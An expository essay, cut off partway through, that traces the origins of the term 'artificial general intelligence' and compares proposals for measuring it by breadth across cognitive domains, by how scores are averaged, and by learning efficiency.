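# Defining artificial general intelligence by breadth and learning from few examples, and why passing exams is not enough

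## What "general" was meant to add to "artificial intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence whose abilities are not confined to one task or field. Definitions differ on how general and how capable such a system has to be. The disagreement matters because AI companies are pursuing AGI and have begun to announce that it has arrived. In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive and OpenAI's president both said they thought AGI was here, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

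In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that law graduates in the United States take before they can practise. In a person, a pass is evidence of years of study and a fair amount of reasoning ability. Yet few researchers called GPT-4 an AGI. A group at Microsoft described it as showing "sparks of AGI", a phrase that Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists among many competing uses of the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford did argue that year that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, they based the claim on language models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The original purpose of the word "general" helps explain why passing a hard exam did not settle whether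 GPT-4 was an AGI.

### Where the term came from

The ambition is as old as the field. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, in which he and three co-authors conjectured that a machine could simulate learning and every other feature of intelligence. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the phrase. Bender argues that McCarthy needed a label to sell a set of diverse problems to a funder, and that the label has since spread to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, translate text or match photographs of faces. One can accept this description without accepting the claim about McCarthy's motives, since most of what people called AI by the end of the twentieth century was a collection of specialized programs.

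Mark Gubrud added "general" to "artificial intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take a person's place in practically any industrial or military operation. The systems did not have to be conscious. Gubrud worried that they would remove a limit people had always placed on how fast a country could arm, since people get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being herded into wars. If machines replace people in only some jobs, the remaining jobs still limit how fast a country can arm. Removing the limit takes machines that can run the mine and the factory, fly the aircraft and plan the battle, so the argument only works if the systems are general.

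The name spread from a later coinage. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build broadly capable machines, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post of August 2011, that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, dates this to 2001. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's earlier use only some years afterwards.

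The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a rival term, "strong AI", for roughly the same idea. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd name for a program that played chess as well as Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the view that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also appealed because it recalled the g factor, the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

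Goertzel's post gives 2005 as the book's year of publication, but the publisher's page for the volume, which he edited with Pennachin, dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006. The same page quotes Marvin Minsky, one of McCarthy's co-authors at Dartmouth, complaining in 2000 that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008 turned the book's title into the name of a research community. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the workshop revealed how many AI researchers had been keeping their interest in AGI quiet to protect their reputations.

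Some colleagues resented the label. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative", because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on games and other small problems. She added that work on many of those small problems later helped advance machine intelligence.

### Generality and skill are different things

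The book contrasted artificial general intelligence with "narrow AI", a term that Goertzel (2007) believed had come from Kurzweil. Its opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* by Pennachin and Goertzel, explains narrow AI mostly through examples, such as programs that play chess, diagnose illness, drive cars or do algebra. A pocket calculator is the plainest case. It multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do nothing with a sentence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was likewise useless for tasks unrelated to chess, such as planning a holiday.

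Narrowness comes in degrees. *AI as IA* (2025) counts both Deep Blue and AlphaZero as narrow, but ranks Deep Blue as the narrower because AlphaZero, a later program from Google, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). According to *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, a system would no longer be narrow if it could transfer what it knows from one setting to another and pick up new skills without separate retraining for each task.

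A system's generality does not depend on how well it performs. Musser's article contrasts calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Those models would attempt a poem, a translation or a piece of advice, and do each poorly. Agüera y Arcas explains that the models train on a single task, predicting the next word of a text, but that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so one can ask them for an open-ended range of things. Human abilities do not seem to depend on language in this way, since brain damage can take away someone's language and leave mathematics and chess intact. If learning language does lead to every other ability, that is true of these models and not of minds in general.

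Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, turned the distinction into two scales. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes both definitions. A system's generality therefore depends on where the performance threshold is set. The same model could be general if the threshold is the level of an unskilled adult, but narrow if it is the level of an expert.

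On these scales, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means performing at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) keep the two dimensions but propose five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their objection as being that Morris and colleagues grade performance in several levels but classify generality only as narrow or general.

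It makes sense to treat generality as a matter of degree because no real system can be completely general. Goertzel concedes in his post that every real system will be better at some problems than at others, and for that reason he proposes a mathematical measure of the degree of generality in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). People's abilities are uneven too. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most of us estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because abilities trade off against each other. For example, the flexibility that makes young children fast learners also makes them poor long-term planners. This is a good argument against a system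 that excels at everything at once, but a weaker one against comparing narrow and general systems, since a child is still far more general than a calculator.

Part of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from confusing breadth with level of performance. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which is performance far above the human level. Someone who uses the word that way and someone who uses it for breadth alone can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

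### Breadth and learning as separate conditions

The early definitions required an AGI to learn to solve new problems as well as handle a range of them. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition from the 2006 book, in which AGI systems can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. The definition also required some self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Later schemes tend to treat these separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that *Levels of AGI* grades autonomy on its own scale and does not require it for generality.

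Learning has lasted better as part of the definition. Two of the five abilities that Pennachin and Goertzel expect of an AGI are learning from the environment, other systems and teachers, and learning from experience with new types of problem. The other three are solving problems without restriction to a domain, working efficiently in particular domains, and combining general with specialised skills. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume on the foundations of the field likewise describes a general-purpose capability that includes generalising to fundamentally new areas.

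Many modern definitions keep both requirements and sharpen them. Domain breadth is the number of different kinds of cognitive task a system can do at a stated level. Few-shot learning is learning a new task from a handful of examples or a short period of practice. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a system that improves with experience but set no limit on how much experience it could use, so the restriction to a few examples is an addition.

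A system could have breadth without being able to learn from few examples, or the reverse. Cyc, a project Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, used a large trained staff to try to write down all of human common sense in formal logic. It never came close, but a finished Cyc could have answered questions about subjects as varied as cooking, weather, contracts and family quarrels. It would have had breadth, but somebody would still have had to type in anything new. By contrast, a handwriting program that could read an unfamiliar alphabet after seeing one specimen of each letter would be very good at learning from few examples, but it would lack breadth because it could do nothing except read handwriting.

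Today's language models raise the question in a less clear-cut form, because nobody typed in their knowledge, but they needed an enormous amount of text to acquire it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would still learn and reason better. The IEEE overview reports a related argument that current systems owe their breadth to the size of their training data and would do worse on truly new problems.

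### How models learn, and how researchers test them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model over a huge collection of text, called the training data, and adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to make the next ones slightly better. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, and release it with its parameters fixed.

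There are two common ways to teach the released model something new. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of the new task, adjusting its parameters again. In-context learning puts the examples in the model's input and leaves the parameters unchanged. For example, a user might tell a model that in a made-up language one *tav* is two *tavimo* and one *rel* is two *relimo*, then ask for two *dosk*. If the model answers *doskimo*, it has picked up a rule from two examples. Because its parameters haven't changed, it won't have the rule in a new conversation unless the user supplies it again or the software has saved it. In-context learning is the form of few-shot learning that matters most for language models. It is also hard to interpret, because the training data contain many languages that form plurals with an ending, and the model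 may only have had to recognise a familiar pattern.

Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A bar exam becomes a benchmark when someone gives it to a model. The score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which controls what the model sees, what it remembers between steps and which tools it can use. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and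 because people use the whole system.

A model can also score well on a test because its training data included the questions. Training data usually includes much of the public internet, where exams and benchmarks are published, often with answers. Researchers call this contamination, and the term covers close copies of the questions as well as exact ones. A contaminated test may measure recall instead of the reasoning it was designed to measure. The best protection is a held-out test, whose questions stay private. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. They also want any people compared with the model to get the same instructions, examples and tools.

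Even a clean benchmark becomes saturated once the best systems score close to the maximum. The remaining differences between their scores may come from chance or a few badly written questions, so the test can no longer show which system is better. It still shows that systems can do its tasks, but not how much further their abilities go.

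## Breadth: which domains count, how well, and how the scores are combined

If generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some level of performance, then measuring it requires choosing the tasks, the level, and how to treat a system that is excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. Researchers have published three detailed schemes since 2023, two of them from Google DeepMind. The schemes differ on all three choices, by enough to change the verdict on a given model.

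### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems in a grid, with six rows for performance and two columns for generality, narrow and general. A system belongs in the general column if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Metacognition usually means knowledge and control of one's own thinking, but Morris and colleagues use it more loosely, to cover learning, knowing when to ask for help and modelling what other people think.

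| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Software that passes tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None in 2023 |
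| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

Level 4 is the old "Virtuoso" level under a new name, which the authors adopted in a revision of September 2025.

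The percentiles depend on the reference group, the people a system is compared with. Above the Emerging level, Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a model's English prose with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels more demanding than they look. A chess program as good as the median chess player would beat nearly all adults, because most adults play badly or not at all. Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, although it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible lettering. It would presumably have ranked lower against people who draw for a living.

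A system is at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and factual accuracy, so they classed the models as Emerging AGI. Their grid also lists them as Competent Narrow AI for the few tasks they did well. This double entry may be why *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) incorrectly describes the paper as denying that current systems are at any level of AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* interprets the paper correctly and places the models of about 2024 at the Emerging level. The 2025 revision of the Morris paper repeats the 2023 assessments, so its statement that nobody has achieved Competent AGI does not cover newer models.

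Morris and colleagues consider learning essential because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it. They cite François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, but they don't adopt a measure of efficiency. A system that needed ten thousand examples of a new task could satisfy their wording just as well as one that needed three.

The grid helps show where people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because different definitions belong on different rows. According to Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI arrived in 2023 is true of Emerging AGI. Several older definitions, including Shane Legg's, fit Competent AGI best, while OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work is closer to Exceptional AGI.

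Nobody can run the grid as a test, because the authors chose not to propose a benchmark. They leave open which tasks it should include, what share a system must pass and whether some tasks, such as learning, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Until someone settles these questions, placing a model on the grid is an informed judgement, and two careful people could place it differently.

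### A checklist from tests of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a much more concrete scheme. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the language-model critic Gary Marcus and the intelligence researcher Kevin McGrew.

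The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the usual framework for designing intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many kinds of test to large numbers of people and looking at which scores rise and fall together, a technique called factor analysis. For example, if people who are good at remembering digits also tend to be good at remembering words, both tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, fewer broad ones such as reasoning and memory above them, and the general factor *g* at the top.

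Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and gave each 10% of an "AGI Score", with 100% meaning AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to proofreading a long document | 6% | 10% |
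| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, other people's beliefs, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information between sessions | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 4% | 4% |
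| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing.

A single exam can earn little credit under the rules for general knowledge. Science is worth 2%, with 1% for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full 2% for proficiency in two or all three. For chemistry, proficiency means a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take for university credit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher. Social science and history are also capped at 2% each, so a model with top marks on all thirteen AP exams listed in these three areas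 would get 6%. Hendrycks and colleagues would still want to check such a model for memorization, for example by rewording the questions. They set out to measure cognitive abilities rather than specialized professional know-how, so the bar exam is not on the list.

Other items are tests that clinical psychologists use. Raven's Progressive Matrices are grids of shapes that follow a pattern, with one shape missing. There are two private sets, each given in pictures and in words. In each format, a model earns 1% of the total score if it reaches the human median, or 2% if it reaches the 90th percentile. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the person or model sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. This item comes close to testing few-shot learning, but it is worth only 1% of the total, which a model earns by making fewer than 15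 errors. GPT-5 did not earn it.

The memory tests measure whether learning lasts. The tester might teach a model a made-up cipher, introduce it to several fictional people or give it a 3,000-word story, then ask about this material after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester must ask the questions in a new session with external tools switched off. Both models scored zero on every part, as expected when a model's parameters stay fixed after release.

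Developers can work around the problem by giving the model a very long input or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and that searching a database is a poor substitute for memory that develops with experience. A user who only wants the system to remember yesterday's conversation may not care how it does so. The distinction matters when the workaround fails on harder tasks, which has to be tested for each system.

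The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require, among other things, competition-level algebra, multivariate calculus and a 90th-percentile score on Raven's matrices. Many people with university degrees would fall short on at least one requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension they test.

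Because the scheme specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, testers can switch to better questions as old ones leak or become too easy. But grading takes judgement, and the authors expect different people to give different scores. Their own score for GPT-5 was 58% in an earlier version.

A bigger limitation is that the published scores are old. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so later models have no official AGI Score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that most of the remaining progress towards AGI needs only ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had increased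 his confidence in those dates.

### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues argued that existing benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several of the others.

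Evaluators first give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, and they plot the ten results as a profile. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. This is a lower bar than the skilled adults Morris and colleagues use. A model that writes legal prose better than 95% of high-school graduates might still be a poor writer by lawyers' standards.

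They interpret several kinds of profile without calling any of them AGI. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, although they would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

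They also want evaluators to report how uncertain each result is. A test of attention may also depend on reading, and a model may give a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, especially on tasks with many steps.

The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, because the tests needed to profile real ones did not exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks for other abilities were public and so open to contamination. When DeepMind announced the framework, the researchers also launched a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to build the missing evaluations. The framework is better designed than the AGI Score in some ways, particularly in its use of human comparisons, but it has not yet produced results for any actual model.

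Both lists have ten entries, but they only partly match. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Mathematics is its own domain in the AGI Score but not in the DeepMind list. Social cognition is a whole faculty in the DeepMind list, while the AGI Score spreads social skills over several domains, with 2% for working out what other people believe.

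These choices affect the total even when the model's answers stay the same. Merging knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into a single domain of acquired knowledge, and weighting the resulting eight domains equally, would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 47%. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory and leaving out speed instead would raise the score to 65%.

### How to combine uneven scores

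The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so strengths offset weaknesses point for point. A model that gains ten points in mathematics and loses ten in memory keeps the same total. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a 90% score and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore advise reporting the whole profile along with the total.

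Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average instead. The starting point is a family of averages called generalized means. For *n* domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a number *p*, the mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. This gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, when *p* is −1. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores. The lower *p* is, the more a weak domain pulls down the result, and as *p* approaches minus infinity the result approaches the weakest domain's score.

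Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 5% in the tenth, and its developers then raise the weak domain to 50%.

| Mean | *p* | Weak domain at 5% | Weak domain at 50% | How far strengths make up for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 81.5% | 86% | Fully, point for point |
| Geometric | 0 | about 67% | about 85% | Partly: doubling any one score has the same effect |
| Harmonic | −1 | about 33% | about 83% | Very little when a score is near zero |
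| Minimum | −∞ | 5% | 50% | Not at all |

The harmonic mean is so low in the first case because the reciprocal of a small number is large. The nine domains that score 90 add a total of 9 × 1/90 = 0.1 to the sum of reciprocals, while the one that scores 5 adds 1/5 = 0.2. The harmonic mean is therefore 10/0.3, or about 33. Raising the weak domain's score from 5 to 50 adds 4.5 points to the arithmetic mean and 50 to the harmonic mean.

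Fourati doesn't choose a single value of *p*. The coherence-based measure averages the results for every value between −1 and 1:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The example system would score about 63% if its weak domain were at 5%. Using the earlier version of the domain scores, Fourati finds that GPT-5's score drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

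Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its score of zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however good the other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. That result largely reflects the choice of floor. It would be about 31% with a floor of one thousandth and about 8% with a floor of one billionth, although no test could distinguish these three levels of memory.

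The combined measure is less sensitive to the floor, but a zero still lowers it sharply. A system with nine perfect domains and one at zero would score under 40%. Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, while the coherence-based measure would rise from 24% to about 55%. Someone who saw only the coherence-based scores might think the model had improved at nearly everything.

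Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with results on other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, which is closer to the lower figure of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a set of difficult reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and there is no reason to expect it to equal a measure of balance across ten domains.

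The better argument starts from the tasks people want a general system to do. If each task used only one ability, a system with one weak domain would still do most tasks well, and the arithmetic mean would be a fair summary. But the weak domain would hurt performance on every task if they all used all ten abilities. If the example system's scores were its chances of getting a step right, it would finish a job with one step from each domain about 2% of the time, which is lower than its harmonic mean. Real work falls between these extremes. Fourati points out that human abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable storage. How far this holds for AI systems probably depends on how well they can work around their weak abilities.

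The other two schemes don't average scores, but they still have to handle uneven ones. Morris and colleagues in effect count tasks, so a system can fail completely at a minority of them and keep its level. Burnell and colleagues' profiles work more like a minimum, because a single faculty below the median marks a system as significantly weak. Suppose the example system's scores were percentiles, the 90th in nine areas and the 5th in one. Morris and colleagues could call it Expert AGI, Burnell and colleagues would say it had a significant cognitive weakness, and both would be right. If the weak area were learning, the system's place on Morris and colleagues' grid would depend on whether learning is compulsory, which they leave open.

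### Human categories and machine abilities

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and they may not vary in the same way among machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not store a new memory, which would be an unusual combination in a student. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition don't matter for AI systems, and that AI systems have processes people lack. Morris and colleagues warn that researchers should check whether a psychological test suits computers before using it on them.

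There is some evidence of a general factor among language models. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests in 2024 and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cautions that such a result does not show that machine abilities divide up as CHC theory says, or that the pattern will hold for later systems. The correlation may come from differences in scale, since Hendrycks and colleagues note that performance across many abilities rises with the computing power used in training.

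*When benchmark inferences do not compose* also reports a study that ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires designed for people. This ranking did not match the ranking by how the models behaved on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two ran in opposite directions. The result shows that a score on a human test can lose its meaning when a machine takes the test, although these questionnaires did not measure ability.

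One reply is that the human categories only set a standard. If the question is whether a machine can do what an educated person can, it doesn't matter whether memory and reasoning are separate parts of the machine. This reply works if the score is only a record of the tasks a system passed, but not if someone uses it to predict performance on untested tasks, which is what people usually want from a measure of general ability. A high score on Raven's matrices predicts a good deal about a person because of correlations psychologists have found in people. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that such correlations may not hold for AI, and say they weight all ten domains equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine.

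### Lists without an end

No list can include every task that a general system might face. In the Australian Computer Society's September 2026 article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, one expert said that because of the word "general", there would probably never be a single test for AGI. Morris and colleagues agree that nobody can write the full list, and recommend a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. Testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding things that people can typically do and it can't. The case that it qualifies grows stronger as they keep failing to find such things, until the remaining gaps are too odd to matter in practice.

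This is a reasonable way to test a system, but it lets critics keep adding tasks. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 blog post from the market-research firm Forrester, accuses Gary Marcus of doing something similar. Marcus had co-written the 2025 definition, but during the argument over GPT-6 Astra he turned to ten requirements from a bet he had made, and Forrester thinks several of them look more like requirements for superintelligence. A fixed list of tasks stops critics from adding more, but it gives developers a target to train for. Hendrycks and colleagues compromise by fixing the abilities and leaving the questions open, which limits both problems without removing either.

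### Physical skill

All three schemes concentrate on cognitive tasks, so a system could score highly without being able to do a physical task such as making a bed. CHC theory did not force this choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the theory includes touch, smell, coordination and bodily movement, and the paper's generality score has a sensory and motor domain. Hendrycks and colleagues left such abilities out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

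Cognitive and physical abilities are hard to separate. The AGI Score includes reaction time and how fast a system can move a mouse pointer, and Burnell and colleagues count motor movements as a kind of output under generation. Morris and colleagues say physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They also allow that a system might need experience of the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks. If so, cognitive tests should reveal the lack of that experience without using a robot.

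Whether to include physical skill depends on what the definition is for. Gubrud's 1997 argument about arms races depended on machines that could run mines and factories, so a system limited to text and images would not raise the concern he described. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Someone worried about mass unemployment should probably use that threshold rather than the AGI Score.

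### Whether any intelligence is general

Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that no intelligence is general, because abilities trade off against each other. This objection applies whichever domains a definition includes. GPT-5 provides a small example of such a trade-off, since its "thinking" mode helps it reason but often takes a long time to answer.

Gopnik's view is compatible with the general factor, *g*, which psychologists might cite against it, because *g* describes differences between people. Every human brain could make the same compromises between flexibility and planning while some brains worked better than others overall. For the same reason, the existence of *g* doesn't show that human intelligence could handle any problem.

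A measure of breadth can work even if general intelligence isn't a single thing. Morris and colleagues count the tasks on which a system reaches a threshold, which would be possible even if every task used a separate ability. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow a theory that puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy of abilities, but they don't use *g* to calculate their scores.

Gopnik's objection applies more strongly to the idea that a system must reach a human level in every domain at once. Suppose people's scores on Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties followed bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be about one in a thousand. Most people have weak spots, so a machine with none would be unlike most of its reference group. Morris and colleagues accept unevenness by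 asking for most tasks instead of all of them. A stricter rule can still make sense, for example if one machine will do the work of many people with different strengths, but that compares the machine with a team instead of a person.

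## Learning from few examples: intelligence as efficiency

A breadth score records what a system can do on the day of the test, not how it gained that ability. Several researchers think intelligence lies in the learning rather than the resulting skill. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child picks up new things quickly, but the adult avoids mistakes the child would make. They argue that solving a hard problem at once is a sign of experience, and that solving it eventually may take little intelligence, because a system could try a vast number of answers. They conclude that intelligence lies in how quickly the system learns, given the constraints of the problem.

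With machines, it can also be unclear who deserves the credit for a skill. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, describes how people admire a program that solves a hard problem, then learn how it works and decide that its developers solved the problem. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, warns that developers can "buy" skill by giving a system unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. A high score may then be weak evidence of how the system would handle a problem nobody had prepared it for.

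### Chollet's definition

The best-known definition of this kind comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes into account what the system already knew, how much it practised and how far the test differed from the practice.

Skill is performance on one task, such as the share of chess games won. Scope is the set of tasks being measured. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while practising. Generalization difficulty is the part of the task that practice doesn't reveal. It is zero for a student who practises on the exact exam questions, and high for one who practises addition and then has to work out subtraction.

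Chollet measures the last three quantities in bits, using algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a solution *S*, written $H(S)$, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. $H(S \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given other information *X*. This length is close to zero if *X* already contains the solution, and no shorter than $H(S)$ if *X* is irrelevant.

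With a few subscripts dropped, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

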